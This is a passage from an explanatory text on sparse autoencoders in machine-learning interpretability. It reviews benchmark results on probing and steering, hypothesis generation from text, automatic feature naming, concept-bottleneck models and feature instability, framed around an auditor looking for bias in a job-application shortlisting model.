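If SAE features correspond to concepts, they should make it easier to detect a concept from a few examples. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on the front page. They used the activations of Google's language model Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text.

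For each task, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average values differed most between the positive and negative examples. They compared this with five standard methods trained directly on the activations, including ordinary logistic regression and a small neural network.

Reporting the best test result from many SAEs would have given SAE probes an unfair advantage over the other methods. The team therefore simulated a practitioner who picks the method that does best on validation data and then uses that method's test score. When SAE probes were added to the options, the practitioner picked them for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The team then made the tasks harder by using as few as two training examples, making one class rare, or flipping up to half of the training labels. SAE probes gave no average improvement in any of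 these conditions.

They also did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations of the sentences, its AUC fell to 0.64 because it was inactive on the French phrase.

Kantamneni and colleagues think a weak baseline may explain the small advantage that an earlier study reported for SAE probes. That study took the highest value of each SAE feature across all tokens and did the same for each activation, although a single activation often has no clear meaning. When Kantamneni and colleagues pooled SAE features this way and compared them with baselines that read only the last token, SAE probes won on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. That share fell to 8.7% when they added a baseline that learns which tokens to give more weight.

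### AxBench: detection and steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts, using two sizes of Gemma 2. The concepts were published names of SAE features for these models, so each had a feature meant to represent it. For each concept, another language model wrote 72 responses that included it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary ones as negatives. The test set for detection also contained harder negatives, which used a related word in a different sense.

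In the steering test, each method had to make Gemma include the concept while following an unrelated instruction. A language model graded each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a 0 for any of them makes the overall score 0. Grades of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
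|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen using the labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

LoRA trains a small set of extra weights on responses that include the concept. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns a single direction for both detection and steering. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, as in the previous section's example of the four polite and blunt replies.

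The SAEs' detection AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917 (the two SAE rows) when the team used the training labels to find the best feature for each concept, instead of relying on the features' published names. The SAEs therefore detected concepts poorly mostly because the names didn't fit. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the names tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. Counting words did nearly as well as the best methods, so many of the machine-written texts must have been easy to recognise by their vocabulary, and the small differences near the top of the detection column may not hold for ordinary writing.

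### Why labels helped

A labelled method searches for whatever separates the two sets of examples. An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations, and it learns its features before anyone chooses a concept to look for. A concept that contributes little to the reconstruction may therefore get no feature, and what people consider one concept may be spread over several features, as "living room" apparently was across languages. Peng and colleagues add that the feature values are computed from the activations, so they can't contain more information than the activations do, and in practice they contain less.

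Prompting has a different advantage in the steering test because developers train language models to follow instructions, and "mention the Golden Gate Bridge" is an easy one. Increasing a feature's value changes the model's calculations in a way it wasn't trained to handle. Wu and colleagues found that, with every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following the original instruction.

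According to Peng and colleagues, these results led the interpretability team at Google DeepMind to give SAE research a lower priority.

### Better results from better-chosen features

Jørgensen and Hansen thought AxBench had underrated SAEs because it relied on poor feature names. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball", and measured how well each feature's activity predicted each tag. They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts and features that hardly affected the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature.

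Steering with these features scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA result on several forums, but below prompting. Leaving out the check on whether a feature affected the output made only a modest difference, so features chosen only for matching a tag tended to change the model's writing as expected.

This test was easier than the original, in which every method had to handle the same 500 concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen's method could discard concepts that had no good feature. The tags were also simpler than AxBench's concepts, and prompting scored higher on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that simpler concepts can't fully explain the improvement, because steering nearly matched prompting on the grade for including the concept. Their results suggest that SAEs can contain good directions for some known concepts. But the method needs labelled posts to find those directions, so an auditor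 who hasn't thought of career breaks couldn't use it to find a direction for them.

### Generating hypotheses from text

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses SAEs for a task where nobody supplies the concept. The researcher has a collection of texts, each with an outcome, such as how many people clicked on a headline, and wants to know what in the texts predicts that outcome.

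The HypotheSAEs method has three steps. First, an existing model turns each text into a vector of 1,536 numbers, and the program trains an SAE on these vectors. It then fits a regression that predicts the outcome from the feature values, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero, leaving only the most useful features. Finally, a language model reads texts that activate each remaining feature and describes what they have in common, and this description is the hypothesis.

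| Texts | Outcome | Examples of hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| News headlines | Clicks | More if the headline mentions surprise or shock, fewer if it asks the reader a question |
| Speeches in the US Congress | Speaker's party | Republican if it discusses illegal immigration, Democratic if it criticises tax breaks for the wealthy |
| Restaurant reviews | Rating | Higher if the writer plans to return, lower if the review mentions food safety |

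The regression selects a feature, but the researcher ends up with a description, which may fit the feature badly. Movva and colleagues proved a limit on how much this can matter. Let $Y$ be the outcome, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $Z$ be 1 for texts that activate the feature and 0 for the rest. The feature's predictive value is the difference in average outcome between the two groups:

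$$S(Z) = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z = 1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z = 0]\,\big|.$$

If $\hat{Z}$ records in the same way whether the description is true of a text, then

$$S(\hat{Z}) \geq S(Z) - \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision}, \text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\hat{Z} = 0], \Pr[Z = 0])}.$$

Precision is the share of texts fitting the description that activate the feature, and recall is the share of texts activating the feature that fit the description. Suppose a feature is active on 10% of headlines, and the average outcome is 0.3 for those headlines and 0.1 for the others, so $S(Z)$ is 0.2. If precision is 0.95 and recall is 0.9, the fraction is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, and the description is guaranteed to separate the headlines by at least 0.09. If either precision or recall falls to 0.8, the fraction exceeds 0.2 and the guarantee no longer holds, though the description might still work.

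Across the three collections, 45 of the method's 60 hypotheses were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for each of three competing methods. For two of the collections, the team reports hypotheses that earlier detailed studies had missed. The method cost less than a tenth as much as recent ones that rely on language models throughout. An SAE computes all its features for a text in a single pass, whereas asking a language model whether each of 1,000 concepts appears in each of 10,000 headlines would take 10 million requests.

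A significant hypothesis still describes only an association. For example, headlines that mention surprise might get more clicks because they tend to cover celebrities. To reduce this problem, *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the second step so that the regression that selects features can also account for other known properties of each text. This helps only with alternative explanations the researcher has already thought of.

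### Tracing what a language model represents

In a 2025 study summarised by Peng and colleagues, Lindsey and colleagues used a close relative of the SAE to look for unexpected concepts inside a language model itself. The model was writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". They wanted to know whether the model planned the rhyme or simply found a suitable word when it reached the end of the second line.

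Immediately after the first line, before the model began the second, a feature for words rhyming with "it" and one for "rabbit" were both active. Further experiments that altered the model's internal activity supported the conclusion that it had planned ahead. In another case, when the model added 36 and 59, one active feature represented answers ending in 5 and another represented sums of a number near 40 and a number near 50. Together they led to 95.

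A labelled probe for "rabbit" might have found the same evidence, but only if someone had already suspected that the model was planning and guessed the planned word. The features also had to be specific, because a feature that responded to all animals would have left it unclear whether the model had already selected a rhyming word.

### Known concepts as inputs, unknown ones as outputs

Peng and colleagues use their distinction between known and unknown concepts to argue that the negative and positive results don't conflict. The studies by Kantamneni and by Wu tested known concepts, which many methods can detect or steer towards well. The work on hypothesis generation and rhymes looked for unknown concepts, and an SAE, unlike logistic regression, can list candidates.

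They also explain why a faulty feature does less harm in discovery than in detection. A feature that misses half of the relevant texts is a bad detector. But if it leads a researcher to suspect that surprise attracts clicks, the researcher can label headlines for surprise directly and test the idea without using the feature again. If the idea is wrong, the researcher loses some time but needn't reach a false conclusion.

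Testing a hypothesis can expose a misleading feature, but it can't reveal a concept for which the SAE has no feature. Testing many features also produces false leads. If none of 65,536 features were related to an outcome, about 3,300 would still look significant if each were tested at the usual 5% level. Researchers therefore need to test the selected hypotheses on new data or correct for the number of tests. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which brings SAEs into economics, combines the search for hypotheses with formal testing for this reason.

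Jørgensen and Hansen's results don't refute Peng and colleagues, who say that SAEs may also prove useful for known concepts. The results do suggest that the earlier failures were due partly to poor names and poorly chosen features, not only to the type of task. The evidence for Peng and colleagues' position needs independent support, because the same five researchers wrote the position paper and the study of hypothesis generation.

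### Asking a language model instead

The position also depends on whether simpler methods can discover unknown concepts equally well. The obvious one is to show a language model the texts and ask what distinguishes them, though Movva and colleagues point out that a language model can consider only a limited number of texts at once. Jiang and colleagues, whose team included the senior author of the negative study of 113 tasks, directly compared this method with sparse autoencoders.

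One experiment compared two methods for finding how one chatbot's answers differ from another's. The SAE method counts how often each feature is active in each set of answers, and a language model summarises the features with the largest differences. In the competing method, a language model reads pairs of answers to the same prompts, proposes differences, and then summarises or groups them. Another language model checked every proposed difference against all the answers. The SAE method found properties whose frequency differed more between the sets of answers, and the competing method cost two to eight times as much. The SAE method also found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models, by about 20 percentage points.

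In another experiment, the team hid ten texts with unusual combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method found these combinations, while the language model found them only in some runs, depending on the order of the texts. On a collection of internet comments, the SAE method also showed that features for offensive language tended to activate with features for race, gender and religion.

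These results support using SAEs for discovery, but the comparison was between a language model with an SAE and one without. The team used Gemini 2.5 Flash for most of this work because of its low cost, and a stronger model might benefit less from an SAE. The SAE's 65,536 features also form more than two billion pairs, and even after automatic filtering a person has to decide which of the surprising pairs matter.

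Kantamneni and colleagues found two cases in which an even simpler method, ordinary logistic regression, was enough. In a dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical, one SAE feature was active on sentences that looked wrong but were labelled "grammatical", which suggested that many labels were mistaken. Logistic regression flagged similar sentences. In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, the best feature responded mostly to punctuation, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The team could also have discovered this by running a logistic regression on other text and checking where it scored highest.

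Both datasets had labels for the final answer, and each had one dominant fault. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that a single classifier gives only one broad direction, while an SAE can separate several independent cues. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this ability on the same kind of problem, looking for linguistic cues that distinguish AI-written text, and reports that they make strong classifiers. The full-stop example shows why someone should read such cues before relying on them, since accuracy alone wouldn't reveal that a cue was an accident of how people collected the texts.

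### What this changes for the auditor

With an SAE, the auditor of the shortlisting model could compute features for all 10,000 applications, select the features that predict rejection, and read the applications that activate them. If one of these features responds to career breaks, the auditor can label some applications for career breaks and compare shortlisting rates with and without them. The auditor can then add a career break to applications, changing nothing else, to test whether it affects the model's decision. Once the career break is a known concept, the labelled methods that performed best in the earlier comparisons are better for monitoring it.

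If the search finds nothing, the auditor is still in a better position than before, having checked thousands of properties instead of four. But a dictionary of features is also a fixed list, even though nobody wrote it, and it can be incomplete. The larger SAEs in Leask's experiments contained information that the smaller ones had missed, and Goodfire's SAE had apparently lost features before its release. An SAE trained on chatbot conversations may have no feature for career breaks, in which case the audit would again find nothing.

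## Naming and checking discovered concepts

Suppose feature 4,217 of the auditor's sparse autoencoder is active on many of the rejected applications. Before the auditor can report or monitor this feature, someone has to say what it responds to and check that the answer is right. Discovery saves the auditor from listing the concepts beforehand, but checking their names carefully still requires labels.

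### Automatic naming

A person can read the texts that activate one feature but not the texts for 65,000 features, so since 2023 researchers have used language models to do this. In the text experiments of *AnyBottle*, published in October 2026, a program collects the documents that activate a feature most strongly, and a language model describes what they have in common. A second language model, which is given only the description, predicts the feature's activity on new documents. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a description that doesn't help.

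Suppose the applications that most strongly activate feature 4,217 all come from people returning to work after a few years with their children. The first model calls the feature "career breaks", as most people would. The second model then predicts 1 for new applications that mention a break and 0 for the others:

| New application | Prediction | True activation |
|---|---|---|
| "I am returning to nursing after three years at home" | 1 | 8 |
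| "I took 2020 off to care for my father" | 1 | 0 |
| "Unemployed from March 2019 to May 2021" | 1 | 0 |
| "Returning to London, I joined a law firm" | 0 | 8 |
| "I have worked at the same bank since 2012" | 0 | 0 |
| "I managed a team of six" | 0 | 0 |

The feature is active on one of the three applications with a break and one of the three without, so the correlation is 0. It responds to the words "returning to", and that description scores 1. The first set of applications couldn't show the difference because each one had both the words and the break.

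The test can also miss the mistake. If it had used only the first, fifth and sixth applications, "career breaks" would also have scored 1. A useful test needs near misses, such as the move back to London, and someone has to think of them or have a way to find them.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, looked for features that matched first letters in 36 SAEs trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. For each letter, they took the most specific feature that was active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. Only 5% of these features roughly matched their letter. The feature for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", so it probably represents something like "b near the start". A description of it scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 score of 0.55 on the whole vocabulary.

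Typical scores are modest. The average correlation was 0.47 for the features that *AnyBottle* selected to classify news articles, and 0.53 for those it selected to classify sentences from medical abstracts. A correlation of 0.5 means that a description accounts for about a quarter of the variation in a feature's activity.

### Bottlenecks built from discovered features

Researchers have also built concept bottlenecks from discovered features, so that nobody has to list the concepts first. In a 2024 method called discover-then-name, Rao and colleagues trained an SAE on CLIP's activations and used its features as the bottleneck. Each feature's direction lies in the same space as CLIP's text vectors, so a program can name the feature after the nearest phrase. This takes little effort, but the nearest available phrase can still be wrong.

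In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (March 2026) point out that this works only with CLIP and can still produce names for things that appear in no image. Their method starts with any trained image classifier and fits an SAE to its activations. For each feature, they give the language model GPT-4.1 ten images that activate it, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't. Five of the inactive images are random, and the other five are those most similar to the active ones. GPT-4.1 then proposes a name for the feature, which must not be the name of a class.

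De Santis and colleagues treat this name as a hypothesis about the feature, so they train a new concept layer as the bottleneck instead of using the SAE's features. For each named concept, GPT-4.1 labels about 1,000 images, half of which activate the feature and half of which don't. It receives the images in grids of 25, which is cheaper than labeling them one at a time but slightly less accurate. The new layer then trains only on the image–concept pairs that have labels.

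The finished model is therefore an ordinary concept bottleneck, trained on machine labels like those described in the section on vision-language models. The SAE provides the concept list and determines which images to label. Selecting images this way greatly reduces the number of labels needed. For ImageNet, the method found 2,648 concepts, so 1,000 labels per concept makes about 2.6 million, whereas labelling all 1.3 million training images for every concept would take about 3.4 billion. At 16 cents per concept for naming and labelling, the ImageNet concepts would cost about $420.

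To compare bottlenecks fairly, the team limited how many concepts each could use per answer. They counted the concepts needed to cover 95% of the total contribution to a class's score. If five concepts contribute 6, 3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first three supply 9.5 out of 10, so the count is 3. With this count held to an average of 5, the accuracies were as follows, in per cent:

| Model | Birds | Skin lesions (average over classes) | ImageNet |
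|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 76.7 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| De Santis and colleagues | 73.7 | 70.1 | 72.2 |
| VLG-CBM, modified | 69.1 | 64.6 | – |
| Label-free bottleneck | 58.1 | 64.3 | 62.2 |
| Discover-then-name (better of two versions) | 48.1 | 42.5 | 60.2 |

The result in the last row is partly due to CLIP's image encoder, while the other bottlenecks could use a network suited to the task. The team had to modify VLG-CBM because the original looks for each concept only in images of the classes to which that concept was assigned. If a concept is marked as present only in photographs of one species, it is nearly a label for that species. When classifying birds, the original version came close to the ordinary network's accuracy with random words as concepts, using only one or two per answer.

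De Santis and colleagues ran the same control on their own method. The real concepts were more accurate than random words with three to five concepts per bird, but the two were about equally accurate with ten or more. The accuracy of the longer explanations is therefore no evidence that the names mean anything. Even the short explanations with random words were much more accurate than guessing.

The new model also predicted its own concepts well, with an AUC of 0.90 on birds and 0.81 on skin lesions. But GPT-4.1 supplied the test labels as well as the training labels. If GPT-4.1 misunderstands a medical term, the new model can score highly by learning the same mistake. For one kind of mole, some concepts were about skin tone. The team suspects that highlighting the skin around the mole slightly altered its appearance and that GPT-4.1 overinterpreted the change.

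### Selecting a small set of features

A dictionary with thousands of features is too large for anyone to check by hand, so *AnyBottle* selects the few that a task needs before naming them. It requires a general image or text encoder, an SAE trained on the encoder's activations, and a "teacher", usually a small network trained to predict the classes from the encoder's output.

The selection works in rounds. A program fits the teacher's scores as well as it can using the features selected so far, and what remains is the residual, $R$. It looks at the images with the largest residuals and finds the regions that the teacher relies on but the current bottleneck doesn't. The features most active in those regions form a shortlist. Each shortlisted feature $j$ gets the score

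$$s_j = \frac{\lVert c_j^{\top} R \rVert}{\lVert c_j \rVert},$$

where $c_j$ lists its activations on all the images, and the program adds the feature with the highest score.

Suppose the residuals for "chainsaw" on three photographs are 1, −2 and 1, so the current features make the chainsaw score too high for the second photograph and too low for the other two. One candidate feature has activations of 2, 0 and 1, and another has 2, 1 and 2. The first scores (2 + 0 + 1)/√5, or about 1.3. The second scores (2 − 2 + 2)/3, or about 0.7, because it is also active on the second photograph, whose chainsaw score should be lower. The program therefore adds the first. On a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, the eleventh round added a feature for toothed chains, which helped with chainsaws, and the fifteenth added one for small spheres, which helped with golf balls.

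*AnyBottle* matched or beat its teacher on four of six image datasets and came within two points on the other two. On five of the six, it used 16 to 60 times fewer features than a linear classifier on the same dictionary. For news articles, about 94 features gave the same 90.4% accuracy as 31,477. A person could read 94 descriptions in an afternoon and notice any that were unrelated to the news.

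The exception was skin lesions, where the method needed 135 features to reach 90% of its final accuracy and more than twice as many to reach 98%. De Santis and colleagues had only 73 concepts for the same collection of images. One likely reason for the difference is that they had trained their classifier on skin lesions before looking for features, while *AnyBottle* used a general encoder.

All three methods need class labels, but they differ in what else they need:

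| Method | Concept labels | Existing models, besides the SAE | Source of the names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discover-then-name | None | CLIP | Nearest phrase in CLIP |
| De Santis and colleagues | About 1,000 per concept, by machine | A trained classifier and GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 |
| *AnyBottle* | None | A general encoder and a teacher | An automated agent, ideally checked by a person |

The agent in the last row tests a name by generating or editing images, for example changing an object's colour to see whether the feature responds to colour or shape. This is feasible for a few dozen features but not for a whole dictionary. The paper leaves verifying the agent's names to future work. It also warns that features are selected for agreement with the teacher, so if the teacher recognises chainsaws by the trees behind them, a feature for trees will be selected and may be named accurately. Someone who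 knows about chainsaws then has to point out that the trees are irrelevant.

### Reserving features for known concepts

An auditor usually has some concepts in mind and suspects there are others. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) designed an SAE for this situation in *AlignSAE*. It reserves one feature, or "slot", for each concept on a list and leaves the other features free.

They tested it on GPT-2, which they had trained to answer questions about 1,000 invented people. Each question concerned one of six things: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer or city of work. The SAE had six slots for these and 10,000 free features. It first learned in the usual way, without labels. A second stage then added three terms to the loss:

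$$L = L_{\text{SAE}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{align}} + \lambda_2 L_{\perp} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{value}}.$$

The first new term uses the concept labels to penalise the SAE unless the slot for the question's subject is much more active than the other five. The second penalises correlation between the slots and the free features, so that information about universities, for example, stays in its slot. The third trains a small extra network to predict the answer from the slots alone.

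At the sixth layer, the right slot was the most active for all ordinary test questions and for 91% of questions with unfamiliar wording. In a standard SAE, each concept was spread over hundreds or thousands of features. The team also tried swapping concepts by asking for a person's birth date and adding the direction of the "university" slot to the activations. They counted a swap as successful only if GPT-2 named that person's university. At the best strength, this worked 84.7% of the time according to the results table, though the abstract gives 94.8%. At five times that strength, it worked only 23% of the time.

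Without the second term, the right slot was still the most active for 69% of the unfamiliar questions, but swaps almost never worked (4.6%). As with the politeness probe in the section on language models, a feature could detect a concept without being able to change it.

Yang and colleagues accept that the neat match between slots and concepts comes from the training and needn't reflect how GPT-2 organises its knowledge. Like every supervised method, theirs needs a list of concepts and a label for each training question. These took no extra work here because a program wrote the questions. The free features still have no names. The second term might make some unlisted concepts harder to find, since it discourages the free features from representing anything that usually accompanies a listed concept. Apart from a preliminary test with 91 concepts, the tests used at most 20.

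El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, go further and assign every feature to a known concept. They wrote about 1,500 prompts for an image generator from a list of attributes such as "blond hair" and "on horseback". Each attribute has its own block of ten numbers, which is zero for every prompt that doesn't mention it. Replacing the block for brown hair with the one for blond hair changed the hair colour in every image the team inspected (more than 50), and sometimes changed other details too. The method lets a user control the listed attributes but can't discover unlisted ones.

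### Different seeds, different features

Naming a feature is useful only if the feature reappears when the SAE is retrained. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations, changing only the random seed. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of an SAE's 131,000 features were shared across seeds. SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active were less stable than those with a sparsity penalty. Barez and colleagues say that the overlap is generally low, often under 50%, and that frequent features with a clear meaning tend to reappear while rare ones vary.

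If the auditor trains a second SAE and finds no counterpart to feature 4,217, it isn't obvious which dictionary to rely on. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in similar form in another training run. Their results are somewhat reassuring, because the stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features each had little effect and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or wording.

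The unstable features still held some real information, however. In a simulation where the team knew the true features, different seeds could recover the same small subspace but divide it along different axes. This is the ambiguity behind the impossibility theorem, where a learner can't distinguish size and colour from two mixtures of them. Two SAEs might find the same plane of variation among applications, but one might have features for "career break" and "part-time work" while the other has two blends of them, each of which a language model would still describe.

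Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are one useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses. This gives the auditor a reason to keep the concept instead of the feature, since labels marking career breaks in applications remain valid whichever SAE suggested the concept. Training several SAEs and comparing them would also help, but it would take more computation, and a rare concept could be missing from most of them and still matter.

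### General features that miss specific cases

A feature can have a sensible name and still be inactive on inputs that fit it. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with "s", which may be inactive on "short" because a feature for that particular word is active instead. In such cases, which researchers call feature absorption, the specific feature's direction includes part of the general one, so the SAE can rebuild the activations with one active feature instead of two.

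Suppose the auditor's SAE has a feature that represents career breaks, but a more specific feature for maternity leave has absorbed part of it. If the general feature is active on 600 applications with career breaks and inactive on another 400 that mention maternity leave, the auditor would count only 60% of the breaks, and most of the missed ones would be women's. The general feature's strongest examples would all be career breaks, so reading them wouldn't reveal the problem.

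The standard check for absorption compares the feature with a linear probe for the same concept. If the probe responds strongly to an input and the feature doesn't, while another active feature points in a similar direction to the probe, absorption is the likely cause. But training the probe takes labelled examples, which the SAE was supposed to make unnecessary.

Absorption may also occur between features that merely overlap, rather than between a general feature and more specific ones. In one SAE that Zhang and colleagues examined, the feature for "s" missed 682 tokens that start with the letter. Another feature, for the fragment "st", was active on 306 of them, but also on "estanding", which starts with "e", so neither feature was a special case of the other. On average, about half of the tokens that activated an absorbing feature didn't start with the letter. Perhaps the SAE divides the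 vocabulary by something other than first letter, in which case "starts with s" is not quite the right name for the first feature.

### A fish missing from the training data

Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when an SAE's training data lacks the concept, the auditor's last worry in the previous section. They used photographs from ten ImageNet classes and trained SAEs on vectors from the image encoder DINOv3, once with all ten classes and once without the tench, a freshwater fish. They then looked for features, or combinations of features that had to be active together, that picked out tench.

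| Type of SAE | F1 with tench in training | F1 without tench |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of active features | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Sparsity penalty | 0.87 | 0.74 |

When the SAE's training data included tench, a single feature of the first type reached 0.98. Without tench in the training data, the SAE had no feature for the fish, but the best combination of features learned from the other nine classes still reached 0.80. For the second type, 94% of the photographs the combination selected were tench, but it selected only 61% of the tench photographs.

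This is encouraging for discovery, but the test was easy. Zhang and colleagues held tench out of the SAE's training but not the encoder's, and DINOv3's vectors already separated the fish from the other classes almost perfectly. More importantly, the team used photographs labelled "tench" to choose the combination. Without those labels, nobody would have known which of the many possible combinations to look at, and an auditor whose SAE has no feature for career breaks has the same problem.

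### Concepts without a ready name

In all these cases, a suitable word already existed. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, may use concepts for which chess players have no word. McGrath and colleagues (2022) probed its network for concepts that players already know. Such probes can confirm that AlphaZero represents a familiar concept, but they can't uncover one that is new to chess.

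Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero's network and, as De Santis and colleagues report, taught them to grandmasters. Teaching a concept tests whether someone can learn to use it, rather than whether its name is right. A player can study positions that illustrate the concept and then try new ones, without anyone describing in words what the positions share.

Such a test needs a control for practice. Suppose a grandmaster finds the right move in three of ten positions before the lesson and six of ten after it. If an equally strong player who studied unrelated positions improves from three to five, most of the gain has nothing to do with the concept. The test also relies heavily on the learner's prior knowledge. An amateur might learn nothing from positions that make sense to a grandmaster, which wouldn't show that the concept was meaningless. Outside chess, it is often harder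 to find people with enough expertise and a score that shows whether they have improved.

### Describing activations in free text

Another approach has a language model describe activations directly, without a dictionary of features. Barez and colleagues discuss two versions. Patchscopes uses a language model to explain its own intermediate activations, and LatentQA trains a model to describe activations in words. A user could ask an open question, such as what the shortlisting model's activations represent about an applicant, and get an answer in a sentence.

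Training a model to describe activations removes the need to list concepts or name thousands of features, but it requires examples of correct descriptions. Somebody has to decide what counts as correct, and those decisions affect what the model will mention. Barez and colleagues add that, like linear probes, these methods don't establish whether the network uses the information they find, which is easier to forget when the description is fluent.

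A free-text answer is also harder to score than a feature's name. A feature has an activation on every input for the second language model to predict, but a sentence such as "the applicant seems unsettled" has no matching set of activations. The model that wrote the sentence may also have guessed from general knowledge. If all it can tell from an activation is that the text is about Paris, it can add that Paris is in France, whether or not the network under study represented that fact. One control would be to ask a model the same question, giving it the text but not the activations. If its answers are just as good, the descriptions are no evidence about the network. Where its answers differ from the descriptions, the auditor has a hypothesis to test on labelled applications.
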